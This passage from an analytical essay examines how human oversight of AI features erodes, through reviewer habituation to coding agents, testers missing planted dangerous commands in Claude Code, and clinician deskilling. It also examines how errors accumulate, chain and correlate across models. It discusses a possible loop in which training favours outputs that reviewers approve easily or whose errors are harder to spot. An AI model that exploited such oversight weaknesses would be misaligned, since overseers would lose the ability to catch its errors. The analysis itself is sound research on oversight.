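Software projects keep unusually good records of human review. A coding agent is an AI program that does programming tasks and submits the result as a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. A human reviewer then approves the pull request, asks for changes or only comments, and can also leave inline comments on particular lines.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI agents made to public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It analysed 11,429 reviews from about seven months of 2025 by the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests. The median reviewer did 17 reviews.

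| Measure | Early reviews | Late reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved (first and last tenth of reviews) | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested (first and last tenth) | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review (first and last tenth) | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median hours from submission to review (first and second half) | 3.9 | 13.5 |

The rise of 14.5 percentage points in approvals is the difference between the first and last tenths of the range. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The two results are compatible, since a steady rise of 14.5 points from the first tenth to the last would put the halves about eight points apart. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and 20% didn't change.

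Yu and colleagues say that requests for changes also fell, from 11.2% in the first half to 5.6% in the second. But the paper's figures for the individual tenths average about 8.9% in the first half and 6.7% in the second, so the figures for the halves can't be right if the tenths are of similar size.

Approval rates rose for agents' code but not for human-written code. Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 37.8% of the human code and 30.7% of the agents' code. By June, they approved only 29.1% of the human code, about ten points less than the agents'. These figures compare groups rather than the same reviewers over time, because only 26 reviewers of agents' code had enough data in both periods.

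Yu and colleagues considered three explanations for the rise in approvals: reviewers had good reason to trust the agents more, a growing backlog pushed them towards approval, or they had habituated. They favour habituation, mainly because of how commenting changed. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote 0.48 fewer inline comments per review, while those whose rate stayed about the same wrote roughly as many as before. Across all reviewers, larger rises in approval went with larger falls in commenting (a correlation of −0.56). Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who merely trusted the agents more would have approved more code but inspected it as thoroughly as before.

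The 13.5 hours before a review are counted from when the agent submitted the code, and most of that time was probably waiting, so the longer delay doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers read more carefully. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers had more work in the queue and spent less time on each item. But their data don't include reading time, and they found no clear link between how long a pull request waited and whether the reviewer approved it, so the evidence that backlog caused the approvals is weak.

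### Why better code could explain the same pattern

The number of comments depends on how many problems the code has as well as on how hard the reviewer looks. If the agents wrote better code later in the year, reviewers who were just as careful as before would have approved more of it, asked for fewer changes and written fewer comments, without approving more human code. The reviewers whose agent-written code improved most would also have shown the largest rise in approvals and the largest fall in comments.

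Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality, and that the four agents for which they ran separate analyses all received updates in 2025. They think the fall in commenting is too large to be a rational response to better code, but without knowing how much the code improved, nobody can say how large a rational response would be. They also assume that reviewers who trust an agent would inspect its code just as thoroughly, which is doubtful because the point of trusting a reliable system is to spend less time checking it.

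They tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of improvements in the code over time by estimating both for each of 343 reviewers. Approval rose with experience for 65% of them, but with the calendar date for only 46%. This is some evidence that better code doesn't fully explain the rise in approval. However, each person's later reviews also have later dates, so the two effects are very hard to separate for someone with 17 reviews. The code could also have improved with a reviewer's experience if the reviewer gave the agent its tasks, since people learn which tasks an agent does well and how to describe them.

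The comparison with human code has a similar weakness. If developers began to hand routine jobs to agents and keep the difficult ones, approval of agents' code would rise and approval of human code would fall, even with no change in scrutiny. The agents' pull requests stayed about the same size through the year, but the size of a change doesn't reliably indicate its difficulty.

Results for individual agents don't show whether the reviewers or the agents changed, either. Approval clearly rose only for GitHub's Copilot, by 9.1 points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 12.3). Repetition should have a similar effect whichever agent wrote the code, but the samples for the other agents were smaller, and the result for one of them, Devin, is compatible with a sizeable rise (3.8 points, −0.8 to 8.3). Among people who had reviewed code from more than one agent, the average rise was between 8.7 and 9.8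 points for Copilot, Devin and OpenAI's Codex. Yu and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that the reviewers had changed, but the results would look much the same if all three agents had improved at once.

One point in favour of habituation is that most reviewers had too little experience of their own to justify relaxing much. Even a reviewer who had seen 17 flawless pull requests in a row could only rule out, with 95% confidence, a defect rate above about 16%. Reviewers may also have relied on colleagues' experience or the agents' reputation.

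Habituation and better code may both have contributed. Suppose 20% of an agent's early changes contain a serious flaw and reviewers catch three-quarters of the flaws. Out of every 100 changes, reviewers then approve five that are flawed. If the agent improves until only 10% of its changes have a flaw, while reviewers relax until they catch half, they still approve five. The project would see no more bugs than before, even though its reviewers had become a third less likely to catch one. It might discover this only when an update made the agent worse. Later bug reports would therefore not be enough to measure scrutiny, and the project would have to plant flaws of known difficulty.

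### A test with planted commands

The AI company Anthropic has run a test of this kind on Claude Code, a coding agent that can run commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests Claude Code makes before it acts in manual mode.

As with override rates, this figure alone doesn't show that users have stopped reading, because most of the requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

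Anthropic chose the planted commands, so better AI can't explain why testers missed them. The decline is good evidence that review gets worse during a session, but it doesn't show that repetition alone was responsible. After 50 harmless requests, testers had reason to expect the next one to be harmless, and they may also have been tired. Some testers who had answered 50 requests may have been hasty from the start.

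Testers also missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early on, so changes during the session account for the smaller part of the problem. They may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from other software, or cared less because the code wasn't their own. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check as the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

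However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for tasks, so they have not given up on review altogether. A plan offers more to disagree with than a single command, though, and some rejections will reflect a change of mind instead of an error in the plan. Users also see fewer plans than permission requests, so they have had less chance to get used to them.

### When oversight changes form

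People can stop approving each step and still supervise the work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. But more experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work before it stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

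Anthropic's interpretation is that beginners approve each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, measuring scrutiny by approvals alone would make oversight seem to disappear when it had moved to a different point in the work.

The rise in interruptions is weak evidence for such a broad claim, though. Experienced users still don't interrupt about 91% of turns, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data as showing that they don't intervene much more often. Some interruptions also aren't oversight. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% the user had already received enough help.

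Experienced users may also set harder tasks. Anthropic found that people interrupt more when tasks are complex, so this could explain part of the increase in interruptions. The comparison also includes both people who stayed with the product and people who had only just tried it, and those who distrusted the agent are less likely to have reached 750 sessions.

Data from Anthropic's own staff come closer to measuring whether trust is justified because they include the agent's success rate. Between August and December 2025, that rate doubled on employees' most challenging tasks, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This pattern would be expected if employees' trust followed the agent's performance. However, they are unusually expert users of their employer's product, and the figures don't show whether they missed a larger share of the remaining errors.

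An office worker has fewer ways to supervise an embedded feature than a programmer has to supervise an agent. A programmer can watch the agent work and stop it halfway, but an email summary arrives complete. A worker who stops checking summaries against the original threads has no later chance to catch a mistake unless a colleague's reply reveals it.

### Tired doctors and an optional tool

Doctors in an emergency department used an AI tool less as their shifts went on. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Nature Medicine* trial of SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models. The trial covered 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool.

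Yesil reports that use fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The odds that a doctor would open the tool also fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). At that rate, a doctor with a 60% chance of using it at the start of a shift would have about a 29% chance after four hours and 10% after eight.

Poor output probably doesn't explain the decline in use, because experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. Doctors were more willing to use the tool again at the start of the next shift, so the decline within shifts isn't due to loss of skill or lasting habituation. Yesil attributes it to fatigue, but crowding or a different mix of work late in a shift could also have contributed. The mix of work could matter because the odds of doctors using the tool were about three times as high for radiology consultations. The cause of the decline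 over four weeks is less clear. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have concluded that the tool didn't help much. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, so doctors who skipped the tool were not obviously giving up a benefit.

The trial measured whether doctors opened the tool, not how carefully they checked its advice. SHAKED was optional, so a tired doctor could avoid checking its advice by not opening it. An embedded feature would have shown its output anyway, and the trial can't show whether a tired doctor would then have ignored that output or accepted it without reading it.

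### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence that routine AI use weakens unaided performance comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspected ones on the live video. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres then did some colonoscopies with AI and some without, depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the introduction. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after, a difference of 6.0 percentage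 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of detection were 31% lower in the later period.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, which makes the drop more surprising than it would be among trainees. It also happened within three months, which is very fast for experts to lose a skill, especially as they were still doing some examinations without help. They may instead have come to expect the software to point things out and looked less actively when it was off. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could show the doctors recordings of adenomas they had missed and ask them to look again.

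The study was observational and had no comparable centre that went without AI over the same months. Patients may have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture. The doctors were also busier, as eligible examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The heavier workload alone could have lowered detection. The result justifies concern and a proper trial, but the six-point drop is not a reliable estimate of how much skill doctors lose by using AI.

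Shahar Shelly of Rambam hospital in Israel, who developed SHAKED, told a conference that doctors' ability to think without help could atrophy, as Tal Shahaf (2026) reports in *בני אדם טועים יותר* ("Humans make more mistakes"). Shelly proposed having doctors complete one step of each decision themselves. Four weeks of data on how often doctors opened the tool can't show whether the warning is right.

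Loss of skill would matter less for some embedded features than for colonoscopy software. A doctor who becomes slower at writing polite messages can still judge whether a message is medically correct. Always reading chart summaries, however, may leave a doctor out of practice at finding the important facts in a long record, which is the skill needed to notice that a summary left something out.

### Whether overseeing AI weakens the overseer

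Mitchell and colleagues state the worry most generally when they write that "oversight degrades the overseer." They start from the "irony of automation", a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine does more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is currently happening, leaving them least prepared for the rare cases when the machine fails and they have to take over.

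They argue that AI agents make this worse. An agent produces plans and actions faster than anyone can read them, and the person supervising it also has their own work to do, so people take shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes the automated tests. These shortcuts save effort but leave developers less familiar with the code they are supposed to review.

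The evidence doesn't fully support the slogan. Much of the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns people who use AI to do a task, not people who check its work. For example, they cite an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, which is weak evidence that a nurse who checks summaries gets worse at checking them. Checking can also build skill if people promptly learn which errors they missed. The claim is more convincing where checking has replaced the work itself and nobody tells the reviewer about mistakes.

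Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that these effects are modest and temporary, because people will learn how far to trust AI agents as they did with search engines and autocomplete. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents' capabilities change. Their reply applies better to a pre-filled order, which is closer to an agent's action, than to a chart summary. A summary is much like a search result, and users may well learn its typical faults.

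Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better tools such as explanations and activity logs will solve the problem. But they point out that a tired reviewer has to read the explanation too, and that explanations can be wrong or increase unwarranted trust. This fits the experiment in which supportive citations made physicians worse at resisting wrong answers. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want organisations to change working practices as well, such as by adding breaks, rotation and audits.

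Mitchell and colleagues also consider the view that human oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems become better aligned with what people want. They worry that inattentive people will give poor ratings, and developers often rely on human ratings to train models towards this alignment. If a developer treats approval as a sign of quality, training will favour outputs that people approve easily, such as confident summaries and simplified plans. Those outputs would encourage reviewers to skim, which would make their approvals less informative.

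Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, not something they have observed. It could arise without anyone intending it. Suppose a vendor tests two versions of a drafting feature and keeps the one whose drafts clinicians edit less. That version may be more accurate, or its errors may be harder to see. The vendor could find out which by having experts check a sample of the approved drafts against the patients' charts.

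## How the risks of low-stakes features add up

Most of the errors that reviewers miss in a low-stakes feature do little harm. The argument's fourth premise is that such harms can still become serious in total. This could happen in four ways. Rare harms can accumulate across a large volume of outputs. An error can pass along a chain of features. A shared cause, such as a faulty AI model, can make many features fail together. And careless habits can carry over from trivial outputs to important ones.

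The calculations for these routes are illustrations with assumed figures. Their results depend on how often an AI output leads to serious harm, which is largely unknown.

### Stakes per output, per feature and in total

The stakes of one output are its expected harm, meaning the chance that it causes harm multiplied by how bad the harm would be. The stakes of a feature are the expected harm from all its outputs over some period, such as a year. Cumulative risk is the total expected harm from all the features in use.

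If feature *i* produces *nᵢ* outputs a year and each has a chance *pᵢ* of causing serious harm, the expected number of serious harms a year is the sum of *nᵢ* × *pᵢ* over all the features. This total grows with the volume of outputs, *nᵢ*. Chaining increases *pᵢ* because a feature makes more mistakes when it works from another feature's errors, and spillover increases it because more mistakes get through when users have stopped checking. A shared cause can make many of the harms happen at once without changing the expected total.

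Low-stakes features can still make rare, serious errors. In Biro's experiment, one drafted reply dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug.

### Volume

Suppose a hospital system has 100 AI features that each produce 1,000 outputs a day, and one output in a million leads to serious harm despite any review. On average, the system would cause one serious harm every ten days, or about 37 a year, while each feature would cause one every 2.7 years.

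Someone who watched a single feature for a year would probably see no serious harm, since about 69% of the features would cause none in that time. To show with 95% confidence that a feature's rate of serious harm was below one in a million, the hospital would need about three million outputs in a row without any. At 1,000 outputs a day, that would take more than eight years, and a vendor that issues quarterly updates would change the software over 30 times in that period.

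The assumed number of features is realistic for a large organisation. Duke Health manages more than 100 algorithms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). The assumed number of outputs is realistic only for popular features. Epic's 16 million chart summaries a month, spread evenly over some 300 organisations, would come to about 1,800 a day at each organisation. But a hospital-wide assistant described in Yuksel's *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (2025) had 14,910 conversations in five months, or roughly 100 a day.

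The one-in-a-million figure is much less certain. It combines the chance that an output contains an error, the chance that the reviewer misses it, and the chance that a missed error does serious harm. For example, 1% of outputs might contain an error, reviewers might miss half of these, and one missed error in 5,000 might do serious harm. If reviewers stopped checking, the 37 harms a year would become 73.

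When the number of outputs rises, oversight can decline further if reviewers start out more careful. In the time-budget model, an increase from 60 to 300 outputs a day would multiply the harm per output more than sevenfold.

### How often summaries and notes are wrong

Researchers have measured errors in AI-written clinical text much better than they have measured the resulting harm. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an evaluation by Bodanki and colleagues of Epic's summaries in a seven-hospital system. They built an AI tool to detect hallucinations, which are details that an AI has made up. The tool split 671 summaries into 40,452 pieces of content and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations, or about seven per summary.

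Some of those flags were probably wrong. Bodanki and colleagues compared the finished detector with physicians' judgments on only five summaries, and the two disagreed on 3% of the content. If the detector had been too strict in every disagreement, the true rate would be closer to 9%. The rate also doesn't measure harm, since an invented allergy and a slightly wrong admission time would each count as one piece of content.

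On average, the tool drew on 5.8% of each patient's notes. Hospital notes often repeat one another, so a good summary may not need most of them, but such a small share raises concern about omissions.

Asgari and colleagues found far fewer hallucinations. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences for their study, which found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. They considered 44% of the hallucinations significant, meaning they could affect the patient's care. At those rates, about one in six 30-sentence notes would contain a significant hallucination. However, the figures combine 18 experimental set-ups, some of which may have performed worse than any product a vendor would sell.

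The two hallucination rates differ eightfold. The tools, the documents and the definitions all differed, so a hospital can't assume that either rate applies to its own software.

AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from a conversation between doctor and patient, also make frequent errors. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of two commercial scribes by a team at the American hospital system MedStar Health. The team turned recordings of 11 real appointments into scripts, then had the scribes draft notes as medical residents read the doctor's part and researchers read the patient's. The 44 notes contained 127 errors, an average of 2.9 each, and 70% of the notes had at least one.

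Omissions made up 69% of the errors. To notice one, a clinician has to remember the conversation, which is harder after seeing several more patients. The mix of errors also differed between the two products, with irrelevant or misplaced text accounting for 25% of one scribe's errors and 6% of the other's.

The MedStar study used few scripts, and Biro and colleagues note that real patients and clinicians vary more in how they speak. The residents who looked for errors may also have missed some. A comparison reported by TechTarget did include background noise, face masks and non-native English speakers, and AI scribes performed less consistently than human clinicians under those conditions.

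Review doesn't reliably remove such errors. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports on a pilot covering 100 hospital admissions. Residents edited a smaller share of the AI-drafted summaries than of the physician-written ones, but senior physicians found more inaccuracies in the AI-drafted ones.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) gives the best indication of how much harm these errors could do. In the study, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5-turbo summarised 100 emergency visits. GPT-4 invented something in 42% of its summaries and left out relevant information in 47%. But the average error scored only 0.57 out of 7 for potential harm, and only three errors scored 4 or more, where 4 means potential for permanent harm. A low-stakes feature should show this pattern of many errors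 and very few dangerous ones.

Those three errors still matter for the volume calculation, because its assumption of one serious harm per million outputs may be too optimistic for emergency summaries. If the errors came from three of the 200 summaries that the two models wrote, 1.5% of drafts could have caused permanent harm. For the assumption to hold, clinicians or later events would have to prevent harm from all but one in 15,000 of those drafts. However, both models are now old, three errors are too few for a reliable rate, and many features write nothing as important as an emergency summary.

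A hospital could replace these guesses with data if staff reported the errors they found. But at the hospital Yuksel describes, users gave less feedback once the assistant became routine. Nicoleta Economou, who directs AI evaluation at Duke Health, told Healthcare Innovation that many settings have no consistent way to link a safety event to a specific AI system.

### Chaining

Suppose an AI summary of a patient's chart feeds a drafted note, the note feeds a billing code, and the code feeds a score that predicts the patient's risk of complications. Suppose also that each step is right 98% of the time when its input is correct. The chance that all four steps are right is 0.98⁴, or 92.2%, so if no later step corrects an earlier error, about 8% of records end up with an error.

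Four unconnected features, each with a 2% chance of error, would also leave an error somewhere in almost 8% of records. But chaining carries errors forward, so the risk score at the end of the chain is wrong for almost 8% of patients instead of 2%. Of the 400 outputs for 100 patients, about 20 would be wrong with chaining and eight without it.

The result depends on whether later steps correct earlier errors. The last column of this table assumes that each later step has a 50% chance of correcting an error it receives.

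| Output | Wrong if every error passes on | Wrong if each later step corrects half |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Note | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Billing code | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Risk score | 7.8% | 3.7% |

With corrections, the error rate levels off at about 4% however long the chain becomes, instead of reaching 18% after ten steps. Many errors also won't carry forward because the next step doesn't use the affected detail. For instance, a clumsy phrase in a summary won't change a billing code.

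Research suggests that language models don't reliably correct plausible errors. A *Lancet Digital Health* study tested 20 models with false medical statements. Errors in realistic discharge notes misled the models more easily than errors in social media conversations, according to HealthLeaders' *Mount Sinai study reveals AI’s 47% error rate with fake docs' notes* (2026). The 47% in the headline is close to the even chance assumed in the table, although the study tested single models on planted errors, not a chain of features. Eyal Klang of Mount Sinai told HIT Consultant (2026) that these systems can treat confident medical language "as true by default". An AI's earlier mistake is likely to be written in that kind of language.

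Chaining also makes errors harder for people to catch. A doctor who doubts a statement in the drafted note might check the summary and find the same statement there. The match looks like confirmation even though the statement in the note came from the summary. To verify the statement, the doctor would have to go back to the original test result or ask the patient.

Bodanki and colleagues compared 385 pairs of summaries, each pair produced by running Epic's tool twice, and found that only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. A doctor who saw both versions might notice a contradiction, but someone who saw only one could pass on a detail that the other lacked. Two features that used the summary at different times could also start from different facts.

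These studies make it plausible that an error can pass from one feature to the next, but none of them traced an error between working features. A hospital could trace one by planting a harmless error in a test patient's chart and searching the later notes, codes and scores for it.

### Shared causes

Suppose all 100 features use the same AI model, and a faulty update raises the chance of serious harm a hundredfold, to one in 10,000 outputs. If the vendor takes a week to fix it, the 700,000 outputs produced that week would cause about 70 serious harms. If each feature had its own model and only one model received a faulty update, the affected feature would cause an average of 0.7 serious harms that week.

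This comparison leaves out the fact that 100 separate models can fail on 100 separate occasions. If each model had one bad week every two years, about one feature would be faulty at any given time. Over the two years, these faults would cause about 70 harms, the same number a shared model would cause in its single bad week. In this example, sharing a model concentrates the harm in one week but doesn't increase the expected total.

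Concentration has some advantages. Staff are more likely to notice 70 harms in a week than one, and a single repair or good update improves every feature. But when every feature is faulty, the hospital has none to fall back on and has to treat many injured patients at once. Staff may also fail to connect the harms, because a wrong dose on one ward and a missed follow-up on another would look like unrelated mistakes.

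Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is a sudden shock, like a disease that destroys a region's only crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that monoculture can make decisions worse even without a shock.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or buy a more accurate ranking from an algorithm, which gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

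If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm to hire has to take the second name on the same list. A human evaluator would have given it a separate ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that, under two conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which the algorithm is better than the human evaluators and each firm does best to use it, whatever the other firm does. At that level, the two hires would still be better on average if both firms used humans. The problem disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, since a perfect ranking would give the firms the two best candidates.

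*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the total loss of quality in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves open how large the loss could be in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own model. Both works are theoretical, and AI features in a hospital don't compete to hire candidates, so neither result applies to them directly. The useful lesson is that people can lose the value of an independent second opinion through choices that each make sense alone.

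### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A hospital might buy features from several vendors to avoid a shared cause of errors, but this helps less if the vendors' models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For a set of 349 models tested on somewhat different questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

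Models from the same company had more of their errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues note that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a similar finding. If the pattern holds and vendors all upgrade to better models, their products will make fewer errors but have more of the remaining ones in common.

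Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who had never met would often choose the same one. A few of the official answers may also be wrong. On those questions, accurate models would agree on the right answer and be marked wrong together, which could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a more recent study, found even more agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The vote did worse than the best model partly because it included weaker ones, but if their errors had been independent, the majority would have outvoted most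 of those errors.

Buyers can't always tell whether two products are independent. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between a Google model and one from the company Writer, but found that the two gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. A hospital that bought one feature built on each model would appear to have diversified.

All of this evidence concerns models' answers to test questions. It supports the claim that separate features can share blind spots, but it doesn't show how often a faulty update reaches many features or how much harm follows when it does.

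### Spillover

An office worker who accepts hundreds of harmless email summaries may get into the habit of accepting whatever an AI panel shows, including a contract summary that matters. When people start out careful, a small drop in care can greatly increase the number of errors they miss. Suppose a doctor catches 90% of the wrong doses in pre-filled orders. If habits formed on trivial outputs reduce this to 80%, twice as many wrong doses get through.

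The most direct evidence comes from computer security. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, ran an online experiment in which people saw a frequent notification unrelated to security, followed by a single security warning. People who had become used to the notification paid less attention to the warning and were less likely to obey it. Vance and colleagues attribute this to generalisation, in which a habit transfers to something similar, rather than to fatigue. The effect depended on how similar the notification and the warning looked and felt.

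A later study with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings*, added two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment. It found that designers can reduce the carry-over by making warnings look different or require a different action. This suggests a particular risk for embedded features, because outputs of very different importance may appear in the same style of panel with the same button.

One clinical study had a similar result. Murad and colleagues found that doctors who had recently seen many other alerts responded less often to an alert about depression. But ignoring alerts, or dismissing warnings as people did in the security experiments, is a different habit from accepting AI drafts, which is the worry here.

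Some evidence also suggests that people do not fully carry over habits from trivial items to serious ones. Doctors at one hospital heeded most of the serious overdose warnings while dismissing nearly all low-level ones, and users of Claude Code reject its plans far more often than its permission requests. Both groups might still have been more careful without the trivial items.

None of this research tests whether approving many trivial AI drafts makes someone less careful with an important one, so spillover has the weakest support of the four routes. To test it, researchers could switch on a trivial drafting feature for a random half of clinicians and compare how many planted dosing errors each half catches in medication orders. If the feature also took up checking time, both halves would need the same amount of time for the orders. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effect of having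 less time for a habit of careless checking.

### Benefits add up too

The volume calculation counts only harms, but small benefits also add up over a large number of outputs. If each output had a two-in-a-million chance of preventing a serious harm, the 100 features would prevent 73 a year while causing 37, and disabling all of them would leave patients worse off.

Features also replace human work that contains errors. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* describes a comparison of AI-written and physician-written accounts of 100 hospital stays. The AI's accounts had more omissions and inaccuracies, but the physicians' were just as likely to contain invented details, and reviewers rated the two about equally overall. A hospital that counted every invented detail in its AI summaries as a harm from AI would overstate the harm, because physicians would also have made such errors.

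Staff may benefit as well. In a ten-week pilot at Stanford, 11 hospital doctors received AI drafts of discharge summaries overnight and could use, edit or ignore them. According to epocrates, the researchers concluded that such tools may be associated with less burnout and carry minimal safety risk. The pilot covered 384 discharges, too few to test the argument that small risks add up over many uses. Even if none of the drafts had led to serious harm, that would have ruled out only serious-harm rates above about 0.8%, or 8,000 in a million.

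The main benefit of many low-stakes features is time. If every output in the volume example saved nine seconds, as Memorial Hermann's drafted messages did, the 100 features would save 250 hours a day. The hospital would gain 2,500 hours, more than a year of one person's full-time work, for each serious harm. Whether that is worth it depends on how the hospital uses the time. If nurses spent those hours with patients, they might easily prevent more than one serious harm. The Stanford researchers warn that the benefit could disappear if hospitals respond by giving doctors more patients.

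The harms of small features add up, but so do the benefits, so a large total harm is not by itself a reason to remove the features. A good overall balance doesn't justify every feature either, since 80 useful ones could hide the damage from 20 that do more harm than good. Benefits can also overlap. For example, a third summary of the same chart saves little time but adds its own errors.

### When features catch each other's errors

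More features can mean more checks. Suppose an AI fills in orders from referral letters, 1% of the orders are wrong, and a dosing alert stops 90% of the wrong ones. Only one order in 1,000 would then be wrong and still get through, so the hospital would be safer with both features than with the pre-filled orders alone.

This works best when the checker doesn't share the other feature's weaknesses. A second language model might misread a referral letter in the same way as the first, but a fixed rule about doses won't, because it doesn't read the letter. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer. The overrating was often especially large for models from the judge's own company.

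Combining different models still brings some benefit. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another study it cites, combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. A hospital can therefore expect a second model to catch some errors, but would be wrong to multiply the two models' error rates as if their errors were independent.

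Changing the method of checking may work better than changing the model. *Theoria* (2026) compared a system that checks a piece of reasoning step by step with two AI judges that assess it as a whole. At least one of the three methods made an error on 15 problems, but on 13 of those (87%) at least one other method was right.

A user would still have to know which method to believe when the methods disagreed. The Colombian test had the same problem: at least one of the 15 models nearly always had the right answer, but the vote often failed to pick it. If the hospital asks a clinician to settle each disagreement, the additional check also gives the clinician more outputs to review. The objection is strongest for checks that can block an obvious error without involving anyone, such as a rule that rejects an impossible dose.

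### Which routes are systemic

Systemic risk is the risk of failures that spread through an institution or a group of institutions, or that affect many parts of it at once. Small, unrelated harms don't meet this definition, however large their total. The hospital in the volume example would cause between 25 and 49 serious harms a year in about 19 years out of 20, and a week with four or more would occur only about once every three years. This would be a serious but steady safety problem, much like ordinary medical error. Volume creates cumulative risk, but the arithmetic doesn't support calling that risk systemic.

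Shared causes do meet the definition, because a faulty model can affect many departments in the same week, and many hospitals if they rely on the same vendor. Epic's large market share makes this a realistic concern, although its features may not all use the same model. Low-stakes features are as exposed to this as any others, and may be more exposed if hospitals monitor them less and so take longer to notice the fault.

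Chaining meets the definition of systemic risk only in some cases. A wrong detail that passes from a summary into a note, a code and a score reaches several parts of the hospital but affects only one patient. The risk becomes systemic when an early step makes the same mistake in many records. For example, a summary tool that always dropped the word "suspected" before a diagnosis would record possible illnesses as confirmed for thousands of patients, and every later feature would use those diagnoses.

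If spillover were common, it would be a systemic problem, because a single habit would weaken a person's review of every feature they use, and colleagues with the same software would probably develop the same habit. The safeguards for separate features would then fail together, even if the features had different vendors and models. The security experiments are a reason to take this possibility seriously, but they fall far short of showing that it happens with AI drafts.

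## Why assessing features one at a time can miss the total

Testing one feature by itself can't show how its mistakes affect the features that use its output, or how much attention it takes from everything else on the screen. The argument's fifth premise is that institutions still assess features one at a time. This premise would be false if hospitals already measured how their features work together, or if regulations required them to.

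### What hospitals evaluate

The most detailed figures on hospitals' own testing come from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the US government's certification programme for health record software. ONC reported in a September 2025 brief that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic health record system in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Predictive AI classifies patients or gives them a risk score, such as their chance of readmission, so these figures provide little information about chart summaries, drafted messages and other generated text.

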